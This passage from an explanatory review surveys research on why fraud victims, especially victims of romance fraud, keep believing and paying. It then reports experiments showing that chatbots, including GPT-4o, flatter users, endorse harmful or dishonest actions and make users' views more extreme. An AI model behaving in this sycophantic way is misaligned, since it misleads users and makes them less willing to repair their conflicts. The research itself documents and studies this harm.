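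Some traits may matter only for frauds that appeal to a wish for money rather than love. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* found that older fraud victims were less conscientious and lower in honesty and humility than non-victims. It proposes that less honest people may see an unfair financial scheme as an opportunity to get ahead. That could apply to someone who joins a crooked investment, but hardly to someone who pays a lover's hospital bill.

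### Repeat victimisation

Unlike surveys, offenders' own records don't depend on victims' memories or their willingness to admit what happened. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes four customer databases that US postal inspectors seized from mail frauds operating between 1999 and 2018. Two of the operations ran fake sweepstakes and lotteries, and two sold fake psychic readings. Together they recorded nearly 11.9 million payments from about 1.38 million people.

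Of these people, 62% had paid more than once. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025), in *Using scammers’ data to estimate the impact and importance*, call those who paid more than 20 times chronic victims. They made up 8.8% of all victims and lost an average of $1,771 each, compared with $251 for victims overall. Together they lost more than $216 million, or 62% of the offenders' takings.

The size of each payment hardly grew. Victims of the psychic frauds who paid repeatedly sent about $20 the first time, $32 the second and roughly the same from then on. Payments to the sweepstakes stayed at around $23. Neither pattern resembles Carol's progress from a phone to her life savings. Payments did become more frequent. The second came 201 days after the first on average, but among people who had already paid more than 20 times, payments were only about 20 days apart.

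This could mean that victims became more committed over time, as the sunk-cost effect would predict. But the databases list payments, not the letters that prompted them, and offenders had good reason to write more often to people who paid. The averages are also drawn from different people. Somebody who pays 30 times in a few years must leave short gaps between payments, so the chronic victims may have been quick to pay from the start.

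Age made a modest difference in whether victims paid again. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan*, which uses the same kind of data, finds that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to do so than those in their 50s, and those under 30 were 24% less likely. Again, nobody knows how many letters each group received.

Surveys find lower rates of repeat victimisation than the databases do. In the British panel, 329 of the 1,057 victims of online fraud, or 31%, had fallen for more than one fraud. (The article's discussion gives 45%, which doesn't match its counts.) The databases count every payment, while the survey counted separate frauds. Carol made payments for a phone, a hospital, an investment, a tax and a fee, but might well tell a survey that she had been defrauded once.

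The only significant difference between repeat victims in the panel and people defrauded once was that repeat victims more often read websites with advice on avoiding fraud. They were no more impulsive, no older and no less educated. Whitty worries that the websites don't work, or even expose readers to offenders. A simpler explanation is that the survey asked repeat victims about the six months before their latest fraud, when they had already been defrauded and so had a reason to read such advice.

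The traits that help predict a first fraud therefore seem to predict little about who will be defrauded again. One reason could be that offenders return to people who have paid before. If so, being on an offender's list may matter more than any of the victim's traits.

### Loneliness and company

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company or closeness. Social isolation is having few contacts, which an outsider could count. A widower with one good friend may feel less lonely than a woman who eats with her family every evening. Loneliness and isolation are both often given as reasons why older people fall for fraud, but they suggest different remedies. If isolation is the problem, more visitors should help.

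In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) could test the two separately. Postal inspectors had intercepted payments on their way to fraudulent mail operations and noted the return addresses. The first list had 16,903 usable entries but only 2,857 different addresses, an average of about six payments per address. After adding a second list, the researchers sent questionnaires to 4,081 addresses and received 934 replies. They analysed the 823 from people aged 60 or over, whose average age was 78.

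Respondents said how often in the past year they had paid in response to each of five kinds of fraud. The average was 7.6 times. More than a third reported no fraud at all, even though someone at their address had sent money to an offender. Some may have been too ashamed to say so, or may still have believed in the prize. But another member of the household could have filled in the form, and some of the intercepted payments were more than a year old by then.

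The questionnaire measured loneliness with three questions about feeling left out, isolated or short of companionship, and the answers were averaged on a scale from 1 to 3. Each additional point was associated with 46% more incidents of fraud (margin of error 28% to 67%), after adjusting for age, income, gambling and other factors. A respondent at the top of the scale would therefore report about twice as many incidents as an otherwise similar respondent at the bottom.

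Social contact had no significant association with the number of incidents people reported. People who lived with others reported 2% more incidents than people who lived alone. Each extra point on a four-point scale of contact with friends and family was associated with 6% fewer incidents, and each extra point for asking trusted people about money was associated with 10% more. When DeLiema and colleagues left out incomplete questionnaires, the increase associated with asking about money rose to 14% and became significant. This is odd if friends and relatives protect people. The researchers suggest that victims may keep the offers secret, as offenders tell them to, or may hear about fraudulent schemes from people they trust. Victims might also start asking for advice because they have lost money.

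Contact may still offer some useful protection, since the figures are compatible with a reduction in incidents of up to 15% for each point. But they make it unlikely that seeing more of one's family protects people as strongly as many assume. Other factors had stronger associations. Buying lottery tickets was associated with 50% more incidents, and being unable to find $2,000 in an emergency was associated with 30% more.

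In *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, Gimm and Beach (2020) found a link between isolation and vulnerability to fraud. They asked 528 people aged 60 or over to judge how credible six fraudulent offers were. On a scale of vulnerability from 0 to 12, the socially isolated scored 2.44 and the others 1.44. But the questionnaire used to identify isolated people includes questions about feeling alone and friendless, so it mixes isolation with loneliness. The participants also judged invented offers on a page, and the results come from only the first round of a longitudinal survey.

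The quality of relationships may matter more than their number. *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support* (Weissberger, 2024) cites a study in which the older people at highest risk of financial exploitation had large social networks but felt they had little support. Weissberger surveyed 342 Israelis aged 60 or over about loneliness, the support they felt they could count on, and their vulnerability to exploitation. Each additional point of loneliness was associated with 1.83 more points of vulnerability among people with little support, compared with 0.92 among those with a lot.

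Feeling well supported weakened the link between loneliness and vulnerability most among the oldest participants, in their 80s and 90s, for whom loneliness then made no significant difference. It did not weaken the link among the youngest, in their early to mid-60s. But the interaction between loneliness and support explained only 1.4% of the variation in vulnerability.

Weissberger's measure of vulnerability also limits what we can conclude about fraud from the finding. It includes strained relationships and psychological difficulties as well as money, so lonely people will tend to score higher even if no one ever cheats them. It also covers exploitation by relatives. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* cites a survey in which family members were responsible for 60% of cases of financial exploitation. People with supportive relatives would be less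 likely to be exploited by their family, but that doesn't mean such relatives could have talked Carol out of trusting Daniel.

### Before and after the fraud

The best way to tell causes from consequences is to question people before anyone defrauds them. The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg and his colleagues did this with data from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed thousands of older Americans every two years since 1992. They followed 4,661 people over 50, of whom 4.3% became victims of fraud. According to the summary in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, people who were younger, were better educated or had more symptoms of depression were more likely to be defrauded. Researchers have also linked financial exploitation to unmet social needs and thin support networks, but mostly with surveys that questioned people only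 once.

Later work with the same data shows how few victims such studies can end up with. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that 5.0% of respondents in 2008 and 10.2% in 2022 reported a fraud in the previous five years. They then tested whether a six-question scale of financial vulnerability, which some participants had answered in 2018, could predict who would report a fraud in 2022. It did. Victims made up 12.5% of the highest-scoring third and 1.9% of the lowest. But only 304 people had answered both sets of questions, so those percentages represent 12 victims and 2. Education predicted fraud in the earlier study but not in this one.

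Evidence that loneliness precedes fraud is even weaker. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, followed 26 people aged 50 or over through 13 check-ins in six months. Loneliness and dissatisfaction with relationships preceded increases in vulnerability to financial exploitation. Vulnerability was again measured by questionnaire, and the sample was too small for a study of actual fraud.

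There is more research on what follows a fraud. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that victims reported depression, anxiety and shame, withdrew from other people and quarrelled with their families. Many of these studies were also one-off surveys, which often can't show whether the fraud or the depression came first. Some researchers take a correlation between the two as a sign that depressed people are at greater risk of fraud, and others as a sign that fraud causes depression. Both could be right, and a victim who becomes depressed after one fraud may then be easier to defraud again.

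Surveys taken after a fraud could understate how much trust contributes to it. Bai and colleagues include a Chinese survey that followed 21,803 people and found that those who were defrauded trusted others less afterwards. Victims in Whitty's panel and in the Chinese police stations were still more trusting than other people, and they may have been even more trusting before the fraud. Surveys of victims can also exaggerate how lonely they were when the offender first wrote, because fraud can break up friendships.

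### Why the findings on loneliness conflict

Buchanan and Whitty found that loneliness did not predict who fell for a romance fraudster, while DeLiema and colleagues found that it was associated with considerably more fraud. The average loneliness scores in Buchanan and Whitty's two surveys help explain the difference. Both surveys used a 20-question scale scored from 20 to 80, on which people typically differ from the average by about 10 points.

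| Group | Average loneliness |
|---|---|
| Dating-site members who had not fallen for a fraudster | 46.3 |
| Dating-site members who had | 48.1 |
| Support-site users who had not fallen for a fraudster | 44.2 |
| Support-site users who had, but lost no money | 44.8 |
| Support-site users who had lost money | 48.7 |

On the support site, people who fell for a fraudster but never paid were hardly lonelier than non-victims. Those who paid were about four points lonelier, a difference that would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Buchanan and Whitty found no effect of loneliness here because their model also adjusted for anxiety, extraversion and romantic beliefs. Lonely people tend to be more anxious and less outgoing, so the adjustment leaves little for loneliness to explain. The adjustment is reasonable for isolating the effect of loneliness from that of personality, but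 if years of loneliness have made someone anxious, it also removes part of the effect of loneliness. DeLiema and colleagues did not adjust for personality.

The two teams also measured different outcomes. Buchanan and Whitty mainly asked whether someone had ever fallen for a fraudster, while DeLiema and colleagues asked how many times someone had paid. Loneliness might have little effect on whether a person believes the first few messages but a larger effect on whether they can bear to stop. Consistent with this, another study cited by Weissberger found that lonelier fraud victims had lost more money and spoke to telemarketers more often each week. If the same is true of AI companions, loneliness would be more relevant to why users stay than to who starts using them.

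Another possible explanation for the figures in the table is that losing money to a false lover made people lonely. In that case, the people who lost the most money should be the loneliest. Buchanan and Whitty found no significant link between loneliness and the amount lost, which counts a little against this explanation and equally against the idea that loneliness keeps victims paying.

The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Everyone in the first survey belonged to a dating site, and loneliness is one of the reasons people join. If lonely people meet more fraudsters because they spend more time on such sites, a comparison among members will miss most of that extra risk. DeLiema and colleagues had no non-victims in their data, since someone at every address on their lists had sent money to an offender at least once. They could show that lonelier victims paid more often, but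 not that lonely people were more likely to become victims.

Finally, the frauds were different. Half of the respondents in the mail survey had paid for a prize, sweepstake or grant, and only 12% reported paying someone who posed as a lover, relative or friend. A lonely person might welcome a letter about a prize, or a call from someone who remembers their name, when a less lonely person would throw the letter away or hang up. Nearly everyone on a dating site hopes for company, so victims there differ less from other users in how lonely they are.

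A study could settle much of this by measuring dating-site members' loneliness when they join and then tracking who loses money, but it would have to be very large. In Buchanan and Whitty's first survey, only about 20 members, or roughly one in 40, had ever lost money to a romance fraudster. At that rate, researchers would need to follow some 8,000 people to observe 200 victims. They would need many more to get an answer within a year or two, because the survey's rate covers all of the members' years of online dating.

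## Interviews with fraud victims about why they kept believing

Surveys suggest that victims of romance fraud idealise love somewhat more than other people. Interviews can follow a victim from the first message to the last payment, at least as the victim remembers it, which a questionnaire can't do. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, describes interviews with 20 people, typically lasting three to five hours. The interviewees were aged 38 to 71, and all but one lived in Britain. Their false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000, and four had believed in the relationship without paying.

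Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency introduced Whitty to some of the victims she interviewed, and others volunteered after answering one of her surveys. They included a man who had been deceived by more than 40 fraudsters. The group is not a cross-section of victims, so most victims may not behave as most of this group did.

### From the first hope to the last payment

Whitty's model has seven stages, the first of which comes before the offender appears. All 20 people interviewed were hoping to find an ideal partner, and one wanted the kind of romance she had read about in Mills and Boon novels. The offender then presented a profile to match. Women were often shown a widowed businessman or an army officer, and heterosexual men a young woman who looked like a model and had a poorly paid job. The age gap was often large, but this seldom struck the victims as odd.

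The next stage is grooming, in which the offender wins the victim's trust in order to abuse it. The offender writes morning and evening, sends poems and encourages the victim to share secrets. People who meet on dating sites usually see each other within weeks, but an offender who claims to work abroad can put off meeting for months. Towards the end of this stage the offender may ask for a present, as Daniel did when he asked Carol for a phone.

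The first serious request for money follows. It usually starts small and grows, but some offenders go straight to a crisis. Fiona had been writing to a man for about a month. He had asked what she wanted from life, learned that she dreamed of living in France, and found out how much money she had. He proposed that they marry and move there, each contributing the same amount. Then she received a plea for help, and she paid more than £90,000 over a weekend. When a victim refuses to pay, the offender returns to grooming or settles for less. Fred could not afford £2,000 for an airfare, so he sent half, and the "woman" told him she could find the rest.

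The offender then keeps presenting new crises or making small requests until the victim runs out of money or learns the truth, usually from the police. In a few cases, when the victim had no money left, the offender pressed them to perform sexual acts on webcam, and sometimes used the recording for blackmail. The last stage is repeat victimisation, by the same offender or a new one.

One man's experience suggests that the offender's patience can matter more than the victim's character. He broke off with one fraudster after two weeks, when the supposed lover claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and to need money. As he talked to Whitty, it became clear that a second fraudster, who claimed to live in Romania, was also deceiving him. This fraudster had waited more than a year before asking for money, and the man thought the relationship was genuine. He is only one case, but his experience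 shows how one person, with the same hopes and knowledge of fraud, responded to two different offenders. Surveys that compare victims with other people can't show this.

### What kept the belief going

Daily contact became a habit that was painful to break. Judy talked to her fraudster for about two hours every night and got an email from him every day. She pointed out that some couples talk less than that. If a message was late, she worried about him until it came, and she said she "felt completely addicted". Victims also reread old messages, which they could not have done with phone calls. The contact made it harder for Judy to doubt the man, because she would have lost what she looked forward to each day, even though it was no evidence that he was real. Of all the mechanisms in the interviews, this one applies most easily to AI companions, which also keep a record of their messages and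 answer at any hour.

Many victims had told the offender things they had never told anyone else. In a later paper on the same 20 people, Buchanan and Whitty report that many experienced the relationship as a kind of therapy. Harvey said it gave him a more positive outlook, because somebody thought of him differently from what he had been hearing. He didn't much mind losing the money. Feeling accepted benefited him while it lasted, even though the acceptance came from a criminal.

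The sunk-cost effect also appears in Whitty's analysis, though her interviewees were usually trying to rescue a relationship rather than an investment. She doesn't quote any victim describing it. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it most clearly in *Mental States*, based on interviews with 17 Chinese victims of online fraud aged 18 to 25. Their losses were much smaller than those of Whitty's interviewees, and the frauds included fake part-time jobs. After losing a large amount, some said they "had to believe" the fraudster, even though they sometimes suspected he was lying, because believing him let them hope to get the money back. A romance fraud victim who stops believing also loses the partner, which most of Whitty's interviewees found harder than losing the money.

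Whitty adds to the theory the idea of the near-win, a term from gambling research. When a slot machine shows three lemons and an orange, the player wins nothing but feels close to winning and plays again. In romance fraud, the near-win is typically a visit that falls through at the last moment. The day after Pam sent money, her fraudster was due to land in Britain and receive a medal. She had already told people about the cocktail party she would attend with him afterwards. She dressed up, spent £50 getting to the airport, and waited for a man in a wheelchair who never came.

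A cancelled visit is evidence against the person who cancels, whereas a near-win on a slot machine gives no information about the next spin. This limits the comparison with gambling, but it helps to separate trust from wishing. Suppose a genuine suitor would miss a promised visit one time in ten, while a fraudster always misses it. A woman who starts out 99.9% sure of him should still be 99% sure after one cancellation and 91% sure after two. After three, she should think it about as likely as not that he is a fraudster. A good excuse would slow the decline, since a man in hospital may have to miss several visits. Trust alone can therefore explain why someone pays for a second plane ticket, but it can't easily explain why she pays for a sixth.

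Secrecy cut victims off from people who might have done this arithmetic for them. One woman broke off contact with a close friend who lived nearby because the friend thought the relationship was a fraud. When the friend turned out to be right, the woman was too ashamed to tell her. Betty hid her losses from her children because the money would have been their inheritance. When she eventually told them part of the story, they stopped speaking to her. Keeping quiet had been a reasonable response to the blame she expected, but it left her without help.

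### Dismissed warnings and forged proof

Most of the people Whitty interviewed said a friend or relative had told them they were being duped. They dismissed the warning, even when it came with examples of similar cases. Three women travelled to Ghana to sign for money they believed they were owed, and armed men held them there for several days. They came home still believing the story and kept paying until the police told them it was a fraud.

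Some victims kept believing even after the police intervened. The police had told Vera that she was dealing with a criminal and asked her to stop. The man had admitted that he was not the person in the photographs, and she had bought him a webcam so that she could see him. Asked why she still talked to him, she first said that she wanted her money back, then that she wanted to catch him, and then that he loved her and she would be alone again without him. In a later conversation, she was planning to send him more money.

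Relatives' posts on internet forums suggest that resistance of this kind is common. In *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify thousands of posts about frauds against older people. Of 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded how the older person responded to a warning, 68% described resistance or continued involvement. On Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, 42% of posts about a family confrontation described continued belief. On Reddit, resistance was more common in romance and investment frauds than in frauds where the offender posed as an official. These figures are probably too high for warnings in general, because a family whose first warning worked has little reason to ask strangers for help.

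Some warnings do work. *My Parents Expectations Were Overwhelming* (2026) describes young victims in Iran who were afraid to tell their parents but confided in a sibling or close friend, whose advice often helped them recognise the fraud and end it. They may have been able to accept the advice because they had asked for it, whereas in the British cases the friend usually seems to have offered an opinion unasked.

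Many of the people who dismissed warnings had checked the lover's story. They asked for proof and received boarding passes, official-looking letters and accurate news from the country where the lover claimed to be. Helen had a document that appeared to come from the US government, explaining why her soldier needed money to go on leave. Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Becomes Detection*, found the same kind of checking among 24 victims in Iran, who tried to verify identities across several platforms while their suspicions slowly grew. Iran prohibits premarital relationships, so asking for help was itself dangerous.

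Sometimes the proof also convinced people who had no wish to believe. Ann's fraudster sent her a huge box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear. If Ann's memory is right, a friend who had been doubtful then told her that she could no longer deny the man was genuine. Ann began to send money after that.

Whitty concludes from these checks that her interviewees did attend to details, but explained away the ones that didn't fit. She therefore rejects the popular theory that excited fraud victims attend to the prize and ignore the details. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam with a Nigerian airline, and even thought of the Nigerian email frauds. When she asked him about it, he said that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work, and she accepted that. Whitty interprets this as an attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance. It also fits Kunda's theory,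 with the offender supplying the case for the belief.

The woman's mistake, if she made one, was to ask the suspect. This kind of checking feels thorough, but it can only produce evidence that the offender is willing to supply. A user who asks a chatbot whether its praise is sincere makes the same mistake.

Victims of romance-baiting investment fraud can get better evidence than a boarding pass. When Carol withdrew $100 from the trading platform, real money arrived in her bank account, and she didn't need a strong wish to believe to find that convincing. Long interviews with such victims would show how much the friendship still mattered once the profits appeared. The large collections of evidence consist of written accounts instead. Acharya and Holz, for example, gathered social media posts by 146 victims and 2,570 accounts from a public database of abuse reports. People write such accounts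 to report a crime or warn others, so they have less reason to describe their private doubts.

### Belief or a bet

Perhaps some victims never fully believed. Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, argues that people are generally hard to persuade of incredible claims, and that they take more care to be right when a lot of money is at stake. Someone who sends thousands of pounds in response to an absurd story is therefore more likely to be gambling that it is true than to be convinced of it.

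Levy's main example is Eve, who was lonely after her marriage broke down and had given up her job because of poor health. "Michael", supposedly a soldier in South Sudan, sent her a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship it to England. She didn't send the £5,000, but she did send smaller sums, including £1,200 when he asked for £2,000 to travel to her. She seems to have been limiting how much money she risked.

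One objection is that people rarely bet so much at such long odds. Nobody pays £1,200 for a lottery ticket. Levy replies that a lottery player can only hope to be rich later, whereas Eve might already have had what she wanted, because if Michael was real, someone loved her now. Each payment let her keep imagining this as her actual life, which was pleasant in itself and offset some of the cost. Levy suggests testing the idea by having a partner who is known to lie some of the time tell gamblers that they have already won. If Levy is right, they should stake more on that claim than on the turn of a card with the same chance of success.

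The theory fits Wen's interviewees, who half suspected the fraudster and carried on. It fits the women who flew to Ghana much less well, since few people would travel to another continent because of a story they thought was probably false. Its premise is also weaker for victims than for the general public. Levy accepts that an absurd story can filter people, because sensible ones stop replying and only the most credulous remain. Some of those who remain may simply believe the story.

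If Levy is right about even some victims, a wish can keep a person paying without first making them believe, so correcting a false belief would not be enough to stop them. Buchanan and Whitty describe two people who came close to this. Both knew the relationship was not real but said they would pay to have it continue. Another interviewee, Paul, knew that his "girlfriend" was probably a man, but said he missed "the person that has been created". Companies that sell artificial partners now offer roughly what these people wanted, without the deception about who is writing.

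### What victims cannot tell an interviewer

Victims interviewed after a fraud know how it ended, and this may distort what they remember. A woman who now sees that the Nigerian airline was a clue may remember being more suspicious of it than she was, and one who feels foolish may remember checking more carefully than she did. Any new couple might move their conversation off a dating site, and *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a review of 41 papers, notes that many victims recognised only in hindsight that the offender had isolated them by doing so.

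Victims may also be wrong about their own motives. Whitty asked them why they thought the criminal had persuaded them, but if Kunda is right that people don't notice their own motivated reasoning, a victim could honestly deny having wanted to believe and still be mistaken. Vera gave three reasons for talking to her fraudster within a few minutes, and no interviewer could tell which of them motivated her.

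The interviews also lack a comparison group. Happy couples who met online may also have written to each other every night, and people who grew suspicious in the first week seldom end up in studies of victims. Even the four interviewees who never paid are of limited use for comparison. Whitty's first paper describes some of them as more sceptical, while the second reports that all four initially didn't pay because they couldn't find the money.

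Messages don't depend on memory, because they record what each person wrote at the time. *The Language of Romance Crimes* (Carter, 2024) analyses 71 extracts from 30 cases. One couple exchanged more than 88,000 messages in eleven months, or over 260 a day. Judy's account of constant contact is therefore quite believable, and she may even have understated it.

The extracts also show how ordinary the manipulation can look. When a woman called Julie asked to take things slowly, the fraudster agreed but added that he hoped she wouldn't hurt his feelings, which made her responsible for his happiness. Another victim, Peggy, told her fraudster, "Dan", that five people on a different site had tried to cheat her, one of them by asking for £10,000 for a hospital operation. Dan said he hoped she hadn't paid and warned her to be careful. Peggy clearly knew about romance fraud and was on guard against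 it, so ignorance can't explain why she trusted him.

Carter chose the extracts and did not compare them with messages between genuine couples, so they can't show which techniques worked. They also don't show what Julie or Peggy thought but didn't write.

### Coercive control

*Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) closely examines the fraudster's language and compares it with coercive control, a pattern of domestic abuse in which one partner dominates the other by isolating, frightening or manipulating them. The fraudster urges secrecy for the sake of the relationship and the victim's own happiness. Other researchers reached a similar view from interviews with 21 victims of romance fraud. They did not ask directly about psychological abuse, but 16 of the victims described treatment that resembled it, according to *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break hearts* (Business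 Report, 2018).

On this view, offenders cause some of the behavior that looks like the victim's own choice. A woman who hides the relationship from her sister may be protecting a belief she cherishes, or she may be following the fraudster's instructions. AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility* reports that fraudsters punish reluctance by replying late, acting cold and making victims feel guilty.

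A fraudster on another continent can't stop his victim from phoning her sister. Before any blackmail begins, his power depends on her wanting to keep him. A late reply, for example, wouldn't hurt her if she didn't care about him. Coercive control and motivated belief are therefore compatible, since he controls her largely through her wish to keep him. Coercive control describes AI companions less well, because a sycophantic chatbot keeps its user by agreeing.

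### Whether the explanation blames the victim

Most of the people Buchanan and Whitty studied blamed themselves, and their families often agreed. Jane's daughter asked how her mother could have spent money on a stranger when she could have bought each of her children a house. Carter objects that research on victims' weaknesses encourages this blame and draws attention away from the criminal. She argues that the crime requires only a determined offender and a person who receives the message, whether or not that person is vulnerable. The resulting shame also keeps victims from reporting the crime or seeking help.

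In *Online Romance Scams And Victimhood*, Sorell and Whitty (2019) ask whether victims ever share responsibility for their losses. They concentrate on three difficult cases: a victim who keeps paying after many cancelled meetings, one who falls for a second or third fraud, and one who pays after the authorities have warned them personally. They conclude that victims sometimes share responsibility, to varying degrees. Compulsion, pressure and excusable ignorance reduce it, while clear warnings, sceptical friends and earlier experience of fraud increase it because they give the victim a chance to stop. Even people who share responsibility are still victims, and they may lose far more than their carelessness deserved.

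Sorell and Whitty also argue that love changes what we can reasonably expect of someone. A man who demanded a hospital's accounts before helping his injured wife would be a poor husband. The victim who pays "Daniel's" doctor without asking questions is behaving as a loving partner should, but towards someone who doesn't exist. They still think the victim can be criticised for forming the belief on poor evidence, but once attached, a victim may no longer be able to weigh the evidence well enough to escape.

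This answers part of Carter's objection. Saying that Carol's wish for company helped keep her deceived describes a cause, and wanting company is not a fault. If she didn't notice how the wish affected her reasoning, that is more a reason to excuse her than to blame her. The people who looked for such a wish to exploit are no less guilty because of it.

How much someone should have known also depends on what others told them. In early 2017, Sorell and Whitty found that all but a few of a dozen leading dating sites did not draw attention to the danger of being asked for money. Most of the information the sites did give was behind links in small print. A dater who had read only the home page had hardly ignored a warning, and the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot user whom nobody had told about sycophancy.

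## Short experiments with flattering chatbots

Fraud victims can describe what they believed, but not what they would have believed if the offender had behaved differently. Researchers can answer that sort of question with chatbots by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a critical one. If the two groups end up with different beliefs, the chatbots' behaviour almost certainly caused the difference. However, most of these experiments last less than half an hour.

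### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. Before recruiting participants, they tested 11 language models on three sets of text. The first was the set of forum quarrels, in which the models sided with about half of the writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The second was 3,027 general requests for advice. The third was 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of these actions.

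The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked on a forum whether that was all right. In the top answer, a user explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

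The headline figure, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, makes the gap sound smaller than it was. On the general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the vaguer replies in other ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and makers have since changed their models, so the exact rates are out of date.

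### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four forum quarrels and read a single reply that either cleared or blamed them. In the first experiment, the reply's tone was also either warm and chatty or neutral. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply.

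The third experiment is closer to real use. Participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on seven-point scales, except for the trust scales, which run from 0 to 7.

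| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
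| Wish to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 10%. The effects on imagined quarrels were about 1.5 to 2.7 times as large, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Participants who had imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

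These results are limited because no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The table therefore compares flattery with criticism, and criticism making people doubt themselves may explain part of each difference. In the live chat, the critical chatbot also blamed everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, so some of those who became less sure of themselves may have been talked out of a correct belief.

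The lack of a neutral reply matters for the preference results too. Participants rated the flattering chatbot about 9% to 15% higher in quality than one that found fault with them whatever they had done. The difference might be smaller if the other chatbot were tactful and sometimes agreed with them.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. It affirmed some people's views on gun control and challenged others', while a third group used the model without special instructions. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended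 the design to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the flattering chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while the challenging chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme. Flattery therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the gap in extremity between the two chatbots. If the same were true of the quarrels, the effects of flattery alone would be roughly half of those in the table, but this is only a guess.

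Talking to the flattering chatbot also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average in intelligence, empathy and other good qualities.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and praise separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's side, while others only praised or disagreed. Flattering chatbots made views more extreme than challenging ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Praise made the conversation more enjoyable but didn't noticeably change opinions. These results fit the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a truthful chatbot misled users just by choosing which facts to report. They also suggest that removing a chatbot's compliments would make it less pleasant but not much less misleading.

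### Results that found no effect

Rathje and colleagues expected GPT-4o to make views more extreme even without instructions to flatter, but it had no significant effect. Most people use chatbots without such instructions. If an ordinary chatbot doesn't flatter enough to change anyone's mind, experiments with deliberately flattering ones provide little evidence about ordinary use.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found the opposite. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. The subject may explain the difference. A chatbot asked about gun control will often set out both sides, whereas one asked to help test somebody's idea may look only for examples that fit it. If so, the risk from an ordinary chatbot would be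 greatest for a user like Tom, who brings a theory that nobody else has argued about.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) also found no significant overall change in opinion after 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot either adapted to the person's opinion or gave both sides, and it was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. People who talked to an adapting chatbot more often kept or strengthened their original opinion (68% to 73%, compared with 57% to 60%). But these figures include everyone whose opinion stayed exactly the same, and the comparison was exploratory. Flattery may have had little effect because few people are personally invested in self-driving cars.

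### Whether users are deceived or want the flattery

Participants in these experiments may have chosen the flattering chatbot because they took it to be the better adviser, rather than because they wanted to be flattered. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, participants consistently chose the flattering chatbot over the one that disagreed, but they also considered the flattering one unbiased and the other highly biased. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues used terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one.

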